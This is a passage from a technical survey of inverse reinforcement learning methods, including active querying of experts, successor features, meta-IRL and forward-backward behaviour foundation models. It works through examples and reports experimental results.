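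Small errors in the estimated dynamics are more dangerous when the reward can depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to state A 51% of the time, another leads there 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead to state B. If the expert picks the first action, we conclude that the expert values A at least as much as B. If we estimate the 51% as 49% from simulator runs, we conclude the opposite. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use a case like this to show that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can shift the set of state-only rewards consistent with the expert's choices by a fixed amount.

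### AceIRL: exploring from a start state

Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for simulators that the learner has to run from a start state. The expert still recommends an action in every state the learner reaches, but the learner has to plan how to reach the informative states.

Their main example, Four Paths, has 41 states, with a central state and four corridors of ten states each. An episode lasts 20 steps. Moves in each direction fail with a different unknown probability of up to 0.3, and a failed move takes the agent the opposite way. If one corridor leads to a carrot and another to a treasure, and the expert recommends the carrot, the expert may prefer carrots, or may prefer the treasure but know that its corridor is very hard to get through. Exploring the treasure's corridor shows whether the second explanation is possible.

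AceIRL works in rounds. It first computes how wrong the estimated reward could be for each state, action and time step. In round $k$, after $n$ visits, this width is

$$C_k^h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R\,\min\!\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{24\,SAH\,n^2}{\delta}.$$

A single count $n$ is enough because each visit provides both a transition and an expert answer.

Next, AceIRL works out how much these widths could matter from the start state. A wide interval at the end of a corridor matters little if no policy is likely to get there. The algorithm therefore adds up the widths along possible trajectories, working backwards from the last step:

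$$E_k^h(s,a) = \min\!\Big((H-h)R,\;\; C_k^h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}E_k^{h+1}(s',a')\Big).$$

This is ordinary planning with uncertainty in place of reward. A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, follows the policy that collects the most uncertainty and stops when $4\max_a E_k^0(s_0,a) \le \epsilon$, where $s_0$ is the start state. The estimated feasible set then meets the required accuracy with probability at least $1-\delta$.

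Full AceIRL changes the greedy version in two ways. First, the greedy version explores where uncertainty is large now, even though reducing it may not take a whole batch of episodes. Full AceIRL instead predicts how often each exploration policy would visit each state-action pair during the next batch, and picks the policy that should leave the least uncertainty afterwards. Second, it ignores uncertainty that affects only clearly bad policies, by inferring a reward from the current data and keeping only the policies whose value under that reward is within a shrinking margin of the best. Finding the exploration policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The stopping rule is the same, except that it takes the maximum over the remaining policies.

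The guaranteed intervals are very wide. In Four Paths, with $\delta = 0.1$, a pair visited 1,000 times at the halfway point still has a width of about 4.7, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. This has little effect on choosing where to go, since only the relative widths matter, but it makes the stopping rule extremely conservative. Lindner and colleagues instead ran their experiments by counting the samples needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. This required knowing the true reward, which a designer using IRL doesn't know.

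The table gives average sample counts over 50 runs, with batches of 50 episodes. Double Chain is a line of 31 states with a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle, and one move in ten goes the wrong way.

| Method | Access to the simulator | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Any state and action | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| TRAVEL (adapted) | Any state and action | 1,560 | 1,120 |
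| Random exploration | From the start state | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL Greedy | From the start state | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Full AceIRL | From the start state | 10,780 | 11,580 |

Full AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain. The greedy version did worse than random exploration in Four Paths, so heading for the greatest uncertainty doesn't always help. Full AceIRL's advantage in Four Paths also depended on batch size. With 200 episodes per batch, it needed 16,160 samples, only slightly fewer than random exploration, and the greedy version needed 52,000. On three small tasks with six to nine states, AceIRL and random exploration performed about equally well, presumably because random movement soon covers such a small space.

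AceIRL has the same worst-case bound as uniform sampling with a generative model, but it needed between five and six times as many samples in these two tasks. Having to start from the beginning is therefore still a substantial disadvantage in practice.

The expert's workload could be much lighter than it appears from the table. The simulated expert was deterministic, so Four Paths required at most 41 × 20 = 820 questions, one for each state and time step. The other 10,000 or so samples could only improve the estimate of the dynamics. A designer with a consistent expert could ask about each state and time step on the first visit and use the simulator without the expert on later visits.

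### Covering everything reachable

AceIRL saves effort by neglecting policies that look bad in the source environment. This is risky if the designer later uses the reward elsewhere. The learner may spend very little time in the mud because every plausible policy in the source avoids it. It may then need to know about the mud in the target, where a short path enters it.

Reward-free exploration is more thorough. It collects enough transitions to plan well for any reward specified afterwards, so it can't skip a reachable region as unimportant. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) builds an IRL algorithm on this idea. The algorithm first explores to find a mixture of policies that covers whatever any policy could reach. It then runs this mixture, and in each state the expert either names an action or says whether the learner's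 action is one an expert might take.

Finally, the algorithm estimates the rewards and subtracts a penalty that is larger where data are scarce. With high probability, none of the resulting estimates exceeds the true reward. Without the penalty, a planner might head for a poorly explored place because the estimate there was too high.

When the required precision is high enough, the number of episodes is at most of order $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ if the estimates must hold for the full range of possible values and penalties. It can be smaller if the designer restricts that range. The guarantee covers every policy in the source environment, but it weights errors by how often the policy visits each state. A state that is almost impossible to reach may therefore still have a badly estimated reward. If the target environment makes that state easy to reach, even reward-free exploration of the source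 isn't enough.

Zhao and colleagues also criticise the error measure behind AceIRL. They construct pairs of IRL problems that are identical under this measure although the rewards they generate are far apart, because the measure doesn't properly account for errors in the dynamics. Their own measure is stricter. By their calculation, AceIRL also needs on the order of $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes if its guarantee has to hold for all rewards at once, so broad coverage takes fewer episodes, relative to AceIRL, than the original bounds suggest.

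The learner can also need more answers when the expert has several acceptable actions. If the expert takes one of them only with probability $\Delta$, the learner needs a number of answers proportional to $1/\Delta$ to discover that it is acceptable. The learner can avoid this with the yes-or-no question, by trying the rare action and asking about it.

### Choosing questions by what the answer would change

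The methods so far treat the expert as optimal, so an answer shows that an action is best but not by how much. Bayesian methods usually allow for mistakes. They start with a prior probability for each candidate reward, and after each answer they raise the probability of the rewards that make that answer more likely. In a common model, the expert chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures the expert's reliability. This resembles the soft-optimal expert, but without the entropy bonus in future values.

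Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in this setting in 2009. Their method queries the expert in the state where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this uncertainty may not matter for what the learner should do. For example, we might be sure that braking is best in some state but unsure whether the expert brakes there 70% or 95% of the time. Another query in that state would improve the estimate without changing the learner's action.

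Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed in 2018 to ask the expert at the state with the largest loss, according to a pessimistic estimate. The loss at a state is how much worse the learner's current policy does than the best policy when both start there. This method uses the expert's time where mistakes could cause large losses. But the loss may come from a decision many steps later, and then it would be better to ask at the state where that decision is made.

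Under a third rule, from Kweon, Hwang and Park in 2023, the learner requests whole trajectories from the start state where the expert's predicted actions are most random. This rule doesn't distinguish between randomness due to uncertainty about the reward and randomness in the expert's own choices. In a jail with no exit, all actions are equally good, so a noisy expert chooses among them at random however well we know the reward. The learner therefore keeps requesting trajectories that start in the jail.

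The alternative that Bajgar and colleagues favour measures how much the answer should change the learner's beliefs about the reward. If the expert starts in state $s_0$ and produces trajectory $\tau$, the expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid r, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0)\big].$$

To estimate the information gain, a program draws rewards from its current beliefs, simulates how an expert with each reward would behave from $s_0$, and checks how well the behaviour identifies the reward. Suppose two rewards are equally plausible. If the expert would leave the mud 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, a single answer gives about 0.53 bits of information about which reward is correct. If the expert would leave 50% of the time under both, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but gives no information.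 In the jail, the expert would behave the same way under every reward, so the information gain is zero.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a six-by-six grid with a jail in one corner. The learner knew which cells held water, mud and lava, but had to infer their three negative rewards. Choosing start states by information gain produced better reward estimates and policies than choosing them at random, while the 2023 rule selected only the jail. On a second grid, with random rewards, the 2023 rule beat random choice at first but then stopped improving.

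The learner gained more from each request for a whole trajectory than from each request for a single answer. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner gained more from that many separately chosen single answers than from one trajectory. Which takes less effort depends on the expert. A driver can easily drive for a minute in a simulator, but would probably find it tedious and unnatural to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

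If the designer only wants a good policy, learning the exact reward takes more questions than necessary. Bajgar and colleagues therefore define a second measure, PAC-EIG, which measures information about the learner's mistakes. For each state and alternative action, it distinguishes three cases: the learner's current choice is at least as good, worse by less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, or worse by at least that much. If, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the third case occurs nowhere, the policy loses at most $\epsilon$ overall. Bajgar and colleagues also prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed, the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert. Their method assumes that the learner knows the full dynamics and $\beta$. AceIRL needs neither a known simulator nor a prior, but its analysis assumes an optimal expert.

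### Labelling dangerous trajectories that nobody enters

People sometimes find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called ReQueST, in which a person watches synthetic trajectories and labels each transition good, neutral or unsafe. These labels are more direct evidence than an expert's choices, because the person judges a hazard such as mud explicitly instead of revealing an opinion by avoiding it.

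ReQueST first fits a model of the environment to transitions from random policies. It then uses the model to construct four kinds of trajectory, which

- divide an ensemble of reward models as much as possible;
- have the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the model mistakenly likes;
- have the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- differ as much as possible from those already labelled.

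Each construction also includes a term that favours realistic trajectories. Without it, the search can produce images that make no sense to a person, but if the term is weighted too heavily, the search can't reach the unusual situations it is meant to find. After each round of labelling, the reward models train on the enlarged dataset, and at the end an agent plans with the learned reward.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. The baseline methods didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also transferred better to new starting positions, both in this task and in a car-racing game with image inputs. The differences are large, but the tests changed only where the agent started and kept the same dynamics.

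This approach has two important limits. First, the environment model comes from random behaviour, so it may be wrong about dangerous places that random behaviour rarely reaches. The person would then be judging events that couldn't happen. Second, the labels are categories, and the designer assigns a fixed reward to each. Labelling mud "unsafe" shows that it is bad, but the designer still chooses whether that means −1 or −100. In the version of the example where the short path slips one time in twenty, that choice would determine the best path, which depends on whether $m$ is above or below −1.

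### When the expert's answers are poor or missing

In all of these experiments, programs stood in for the experts and users, and they answered as reliably in strange states as in familiar ones. Real people are probably less reliable in strange states. A good driver has thousands of hours of practice at staying on the road and perhaps none at recovering from a backwards skid, so the expert's answers are likely to be worst in the states where demonstrations are missing.

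Methods that assume an optimal expert can rule out the true reward after a single mistake. If the expert dislikes mud but once says "stay" out of confusion, the learner concludes that $m \ge 0$. A Bayesian learner would shift its beliefs less, but it usually uses the same $\beta$ everywhere, so an expert who is baffled by a situation and answers at random looks like one who doesn't much mind what happens. It would be sensible to let $\beta$ vary with how familiar the situation is, although learning it would take more questions. Where good demonstrations are hard to give, Bajgar and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two trajectories, although this yields less information per question.

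Large state spaces are another obstacle. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) observe in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that none of the earlier algorithms for estimating the feasible set could handle them. Most of the bounds above grow with the number of states.

Often there is no expert to ask, only a fixed set of recordings. Exploration then shrinks only the dynamics term in the error bound. In a state where nobody has recorded the expert's choice, the first term can stay as large as $(H-h)R$ after any number of simulated visits. AceIRL's intervals shrink with every visit only because each visit includes an expert's answer. A designer who applied the same formula to exploration without those answers would become increasingly confident about rewards without new evidence about them.

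## Learning reward features from practice tasks in simulation

When we can't ask the expert about a state, our only evidence about its reward is what the expert did elsewhere. Features let us apply that evidence to that state. Suppose mud is bad only because it is slow and dirty. If the driver's choices in traffic show that a step of slowness is worth −0.5, and their choices between gravel and tarmac show that a step of dirt is worth −0.3, then a step in mud is worth $m = -0.5 - 0.3 = -0.8$. The robot should take the detour, even though the driver never went near the mud.

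This works only if slowness and dirt are the right features. A program can learn features from practice tasks by searching for features that let it compute every task's known reward. It then assumes that the expert's reward depends on the same features, and this assumption acts as a prior over what the expert might want.

### Successor features

As before, the reward is $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are

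$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Each component is the amount of one feature that the agent expects to encounter, with later encounters discounted. The weights don't change over time, so we can take them outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\cdot w\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The dynamics and the policy affect only $\psi$, and the preferences affect only $w$. Separating the first step from the rest gives an equation that a program can use to learn $\psi$ from simulated transitions:

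$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\psi^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

For example, suppose a car drives from a road onto a patch of grass and then to an exit, where it stays. The first feature is 1 on grass, the second is 1 at the exit, and $\gamma = 0.9$. We can compute $\psi$ backwards from the exit. Staying at the exit forever gives $\psi = (0, 10)$. Starting on the grass gives $(1,0) + 0.9\,(0,10) = (1, 9)$, and starting on the road gives $0.9\,(1,9) = (0.9, 8.1)$.

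| State | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Value if $w = (-2, 1)$ | Value if $w = (-10, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (0, 0) | (0.9, 8.1) | 6.3 | −0.9 |
| Grass | (1, 0) | (1, 9) | 7 | −1 |
| Exit | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 |

The last column needed no new simulation, only new weights.

Suppose the driver also has a second route that stays on the road and reaches the exit one step later, with successor features $(0, 7.29)$ at the start. If the driver always chooses this route, then $7.29\,w_{\text{exit}} \ge 0.9\,w_{\text{grass}} + 8.1\,w_{\text{exit}}$, so the penalty for a step on grass must be at least 0.9 times the reward for a step at the exit. If the driver is instead soft-optimal with $w = (-2,1)$, the log-odds of taking the road are 0.99, and the driver takes it about 73% of the time.

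Stored successor features also let the agent act quickly on new weights. The agent computes $\psi\cdot w$ for every policy it has learned and takes the action with the highest result. Researchers call this generalised policy improvement, because with exact successor features the new policy is at least as good as every stored one. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), a study of how people and machines prepare for tasks they don't yet face, describes the same rule for reusing old policies.

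### BASIS: practise first, then watch the expert

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, built an IRL method called BASIS on this algebra. During practice, a neural network outputs $\phi$ and $\psi$, and each practice task $k$ has its own weights $w_k$. For transitions with known reward $r$, training reduces three losses:

- The reward loss, $\|\phi(s,a)\cdot w_k - r\|$, fits the features and weights to the known rewards.
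- The temporal-difference loss, $\|\psi(s,a) - \phi(s,a) - \gamma\psi(s',a')\|$, makes $\psi$ satisfy the equation above. It adjusts $\psi$ to agree with $\phi$, and not the other way round.
- The Bellman loss compares $\psi(s,a)\cdot w_k$ with $r$ plus the discounted, softened maximum of $\psi(s',a')\cdot w_k$ over the next actions. It teaches the agent to perform the task.

The Bellman loss constrains only the weighted total of the components of $\psi$, so errors in two components could cancel for one task but not for another. The temporal-difference loss constrains each component separately.

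After practice, the agent receives demonstrations without rewards. BASIS keeps $\phi$ fixed and starts the expert's weights at the average over the $K$ practice tasks, $w_e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_k$. It then adjusts $w_e$ and $\psi$ to make the recorded actions likely under

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\psi(s,a)\cdot w_e\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\psi(s,a')\cdot w_e\big)},$$

while still applying the temporal-difference loss. The inferred reward is $\phi(s,a)\cdot w_e$. Without the temporal-difference loss, the network could reproduce the expert's actions using a $\psi$ unrelated to $\phi$, and the inferred reward would be meaningless.

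Fixing $\phi$ also removes much of the ambiguity due to potential shaping, because a shaped version of the expert's reward usually isn't a weighted sum of the learned features.

But demonstrations change only the weights that affect the recorded choices. Suppose grass has its own feature, and its weights in three practice tasks were 0, 0 and −3. If the expert never had a chance to cross grass, the fitted weight stays at the average, −1. That weight is an average of numbers the designer chose, though it looks like an estimate of the expert's opinion.

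### Fruit, highways and roundabouts

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in three simulated environments. In Fruit-Picking, a grid game, the agent practised collecting only red, only orange or only green fruit, then watched an expert with an 80% preference for red and a 20% preference for orange. In Highway, it practised ten tasks that differed in target speed, following distance and lane, then watched a driver with a new combination of these preferences. Roundabout was similar, but the car also had to merge.

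The experiments compared BASIS with three baselines. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that can also yield a reward, and IQL (inverse Q-learning) infers a reward directly. The third used the BASIS network but pretrained it on other experts' demonstrations instead of practice. Across ten random seeds, BASIS beat the baselines' best results in all three environments with about a third of the demonstrations or fewer. In Highway, it kept to the expert's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, while the other two baselines showed no clear preference. In Fruit-Picking, it predicted the true reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the baselines did after 1,000.

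It still fell well short of the expert in Fruit-Picking. With 10,000 demonstrations, its return was 15 below the expert's return of 40.

The comparison also favours BASIS because IQ-Learn and IQL had no earlier experience of the environments. The third baseline had some, but it had not mastered its training tasks after the same number of simulator steps. The ablations are more informative about the effect of practice. A version of BASIS without practice matched or beat all three baselines in Fruit-Picking and Highway, so practice can't explain all of BASIS's advantage there. That version did poorly in the more complex Roundabout environment, where a version with practice but without successor features beat two of the three baselines. Full BASIS did better than either version in every environment.

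How far should we expect the learned features to generalise? If $\phi$ reproduces the $K$ practice rewards, it can also reproduce any weighted sum of them:

$$\sum_k c_k r_k = \phi\cdot\Big(\sum_k c_k w_k\Big).$$

Practice only requires the network to represent the rewards of the practice tasks. The Fruit-Picking network had 64 features but only three practice tasks, so the known rewards constrained only three combinations of the features. Those three combinations can readily represent an expert's preference for some mix of red and orange fruit, so this is a fairly easy test.

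Driving preferences can be harder to combine. Suppose the agent practises with target speeds of 25 and 30 m/s, and the expert wants 28. If each practice reward penalizes the squared difference from its target, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a reward that peaks at 28. If each penalizes the absolute difference, no positive weights work, because the weighted sum peaks at 25 or 30 or is flat between them. A task that seems to lie between the practice tasks may therefore be outside the span of their rewards. In Highway, letting $\phi$ change while fitting the expert made little difference, which suggests the features were adequate for that driver.

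### Learning the prior from other demonstrations

Designing practice tasks takes work, and recordings of other people doing other tasks often already exist. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) learns the features from such recordings. It assumes that each demonstrator is soft-optimal for an unknown task. It first finds successor features $\psi$ and weights that explain each demonstrator's choices, then uses the successor features to find features $\phi$, shared by all demonstrators, that satisfy $\phi(s,a) = \psi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s',a')]$.

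This method needs no known rewards, but Filos and colleagues prove that it recovers the features only up to potential shaping, so the learned rewards may fail when the dynamics change. Learning from known practice rewards avoids this problem because $\phi\cdot w_k$ has to match those rewards.

In tests with three runs each, an agent trained on the inferred reward in Roundabout achieved 92% of the return of one trained on the true reward. The best of the other methods, which imitated the experts, achieved 85%. In FruitBot, a game with image inputs, the agent trained on the inferred reward achieved only 35%, slightly less than simple copying. Practice in simulation also improved the agent's predictions of other drivers. Using demonstrations alone, it predicted a little over 80% of their actions in held-out recordings. Accuracy rose to about 95% when it also practised its own tasks with known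 rewards and used that experience to refine the shared features.

The method also adapted quickly to new tasks. In a grid of coloured coins, the agent reached the maximum score on four new combinations of rewarded and penalised colours after one episode. But it observed the rewards in that episode and found the new weights by least squares, which is easier than inferring them from an expert's choices.

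Filos and colleagues also bound the loss from reusing old policies. If the features and successor features are exact, generalised policy improvement loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\|w' - w_j\|,$$

where $w'$ is the new task, $w_j$ are the tasks already demonstrated, and $\phi_{\max}$ bounds the size of the features. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 2. Even when the features can represent the new reward, the stored policies may be poor if no earlier task was similar, and the agent then needs more practice with the new reward.

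Meta-IRL methods use other experts' demonstrations to learn how to infer a reward quickly. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) look for initial network parameters $\theta$ from which a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations give a good reward. For each training task, they take a gradient step on some of the demonstrations, measure the error on the rest, and adjust $\theta$ to reduce that error. Because fitting takes only a few steps, the fitted parameters stay near $\theta$, much as they would under a Gaussian prior centred there. This correspondence is exact only in simple cases and rough for deep networks.

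The method learned a prior from 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, then received five demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded at 52.3% of the tasks that involved moving an object, compared with 42.4% when learning from scratch, and at 90.7% of simple navigation tasks, compared with 87.9%. (The published overall figures are 77.3% and 65.4%, but the first is hard to reconcile with the method's two success rates above, which average 71.5%.) Pretraining a single reward on all tasks and then fine-tuning it did worse than learning from scratch. On a separate map-navigation test, learning from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations, so the prior was mainly useful when demonstrations were scarce.

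Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, instead infer a short code for the task from one demonstration and feed it to the reward network. Their method, PEMIRL, learns from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations, and part of its training objective encourages a strong link between the code and the resulting behaviour, so that the network uses the code. They also tested the method under changed dynamics. When they moved a barrier in a maze, an agent retrained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while copied policies scored about −29. When they disabled two of a simulated ant's legs, the retrained agent scored 153 against the expert's 331, and the copied policies scored below zero.

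Both approaches require training environments and expert demonstrations for many tasks. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) requires demonstrations of related tasks but a simulator only for the new one. Its reward combines the output of a classifier, which predicts whether an action fits the demonstrated task, with a bonus for getting closer, in estimated steps, to states the expert visited. With little discounting, the bonus is close to potential shaping, so it helps the agent return from a bad state but doesn't establish how bad that state was.

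Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, Liu and Zhang's method succeeded 81.2% of the time, compared with 11.0% for PEMIRL. The difference is partly due to the test, which gave every method a fixed training budget and required it to learn only one new task. PEMIRL uses much of its budget to prepare for many tasks. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight didn't. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a basis shared by many demonstrators, but they apply it to the experts' action probabilities rather than to the rewards.

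### When the expert wants something that nobody practised

The main danger is that the expert cares about something the features can't represent. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the usual guarantee for successor-feature methods, that the policies are optimal for rewards in the linear span of the features. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards outside the span, where the fitted reward can be badly wrong even if it is estimated precisely.

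The earlier driver has weights of −2 for grass and 1 for the exit, but suppose the practice tasks rewarded only reaching exits, so there is no grass feature. The driver takes the longer road 73% of the time. The only difference the program can represent is that this route reaches the exit later, so it solves $(7.29 - 8.1)\,w_{\text{exit}} = 0.99$ and gets $w_{\text{exit}} = -1.22$, which implies that the driver dislikes exits. A robot with this reward would avoid the exit altogether. With 10,000 demonstrations the standard error is about 0.03, and more demonstrations of the same choice would only make the wrong answer more precise.

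The fitted reward predicts the 73% perfectly, so we need a different kind of choice to find the error. Suppose the driver also chooses between two roads without grass, one of which reaches the exit a step earlier. The driver takes the quicker road 69% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts 27%. If we refit the weight using equal numbers of both kinds of choice, it comes out at about −0.09, which describes a driver who chooses almost at random.

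Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this symptom to test for missing features. They fix the length of the weight vector and infer its direction together with the expert's reliability $\beta$. If $\beta$ is low for every direction, the expert seems careless under any assumed goal, which suggests that a feature is missing. In one example, a robot arm's features were efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a high $\beta$. It spread its belief over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$ after a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which was not among its features.

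Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like ordinary noise in the test, especially when the features are flexible enough to fit each demonstration. Comparing choices across situations helps distinguish the two. A careless driver would take the quicker route about half the time in both examples, but this driver takes it 27% of the time when it crosses grass and 69% when it doesn't. A program trained to copy the driver would learn these percentages, but no exit weight predicts both. If such a program predicts held-out choices much better than the best-fitting reward does, the features are probably inadequate.

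A designer using BASIS should also check the temporal-difference loss. Accurate predictions of the expert's actions aren't enough, because the method can adjust $\psi$ to match them even if no weights on $\phi$ explain them. If the loss stays high on held-out transitions, $\psi$ and $\phi$ are inconsistent, and the inferred reward doesn't explain the behaviour. More varied practice tasks or features learned from exploration without rewards may solve the problem.

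Sometimes the right feature is available but the demonstrations give little information about its weight. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use simulation to detect this. They simulate policies for many different rewards and record how much each feature varies when a policy optimises it and when it doesn't. If someone carries a coffee cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, the method flags laptop distance, because the person may be indifferent to it or may have been concentrating on not spilling. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, these requests led to more accurate rewards than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the prior over the weights and to choose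 which comparisons to show the person. Both methods need a list of candidate features and can't request information about features missing from it.

The recordings may also lack information that the expert had. For example, a doctor may have seen that a patient was in pain when the hospital's data did not record it. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal, and apply this method to intensive-care data. If large changes are needed, the expert may have been responding to something outside the record, and more practice on the recorded variables would not produce the missing feature.

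## Learning features from exploration without rewards

A network trained on practice tasks learns only the features that the designer's rewards depend on. A program can instead learn features without rewards by exploring the simulator and learning to predict where each of many policies would lead. A behaviour foundation model is a model trained on such reward-free data that yields policies for many rewards without retraining. A demonstration is then needed only to select one of these policies, which takes much less information than learning a policy from scratch.

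### Predicting where a policy leads

The successor measure of a policy counts the future visits to each state after a given start, with later visits discounted:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi).$$

It is an occupancy that starts from a particular state and action. Unlike successor features, it keeps a separate count for every state. For any reward that depends only on the state, the value of an action is therefore

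$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

Take the car that crosses a patch of grass to an exit and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting on the road, $M$ is 1 for the grass and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ for the exit. If the grass is worth −2 and the exit 1, driving on is worth 7. (The earlier table has 6.3 because its sums begin with the current state, which discounts everything afterwards once more.)

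Storing all these counts is the difficulty. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, the successor measure of a single policy has more than a billion entries, and every policy has its own. The forward-backward (FB) representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, compresses them into two networks whose outputs have length $d$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

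Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the exploration data in state $s'$. The forward part $F$ summarises where the agent will go after taking $a$ in $s$, and the backward part $B$ summarises how agents get to $s'$. The vector $z$, also of length $d$, specifies the policy. Putting this into the formula for the value gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)B(s)].$$

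To turn a reward $r$ into a short vector $z_r$, we compute the reward of each state in a sample from the exploration data, multiply it by that state's $B$ and average the results. Training makes $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If the factorisation is exact, this quantity is the policy's own value under $r$ when $z = z_r$, so no change of action would improve the policy, which is therefore optimal for $r$.

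To train the networks, a program draws a transition $(s,a,s')$ and an unrelated state $s^+$ from the exploration data and picks a random $z$. Write $N_z(s,a,x) = F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)$ for the predicted visits to a state $x$, relative to how common $x$ is in the data. The program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(N_z(s,a,s^+) - \gamma\,\bar N_z(s',a',s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[N_z(s,a,s')\big].$$

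The action $a'$ is the one $\pi_z$ would take in $s'$, and the bar marks a prediction from slowly changing copies of the networks. The formula relies on the fact that the future visits from $(s,a)$ consist of the visit to $s'$ plus $\gamma$ times the future visits from $s'$. The squared term makes the predicted visits to a random state agree with the discounted prediction one step later. The last term raises the predicted visits to $s'$, the state that came next. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the formula amounts to least-squares regression on the successor measure divided by $\rho$. Between these updates, the program adjusts $\pi_z$ towards actions with a higher $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Neither step uses a reward from the designer.

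### From a demonstration to a short vector

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, describe several ways to find $z$ from a recording of an expert. Each policy $\pi_z$ aims to maximise a particular reward,

$$r_z(s) = B(s)^\top \big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]\big)^{-1} z,$$

so a single $z$ specifies a policy and also, up to scale, a reward. Whether finding it counts as IRL depends on how we choose it.

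The behavioural cloning method searches for the $z$ that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely under $\pi_z$. Unlike ordinary cloning, which considers all policies, it considers only those that are roughly optimal for some reward. It therefore amounts to maximum-likelihood IRL, because it finds a reward whose near-optimal policy predicts the expert's actions.

Feature matching searches for a $z$ whose policy has the same discounted sums of $B$ as the recording, starting from each state the expert visited. This is Abbeel and Ng's method with learned features, and it shares the limitation that $r_z$ may differ from the expert's reward even when the match is good.

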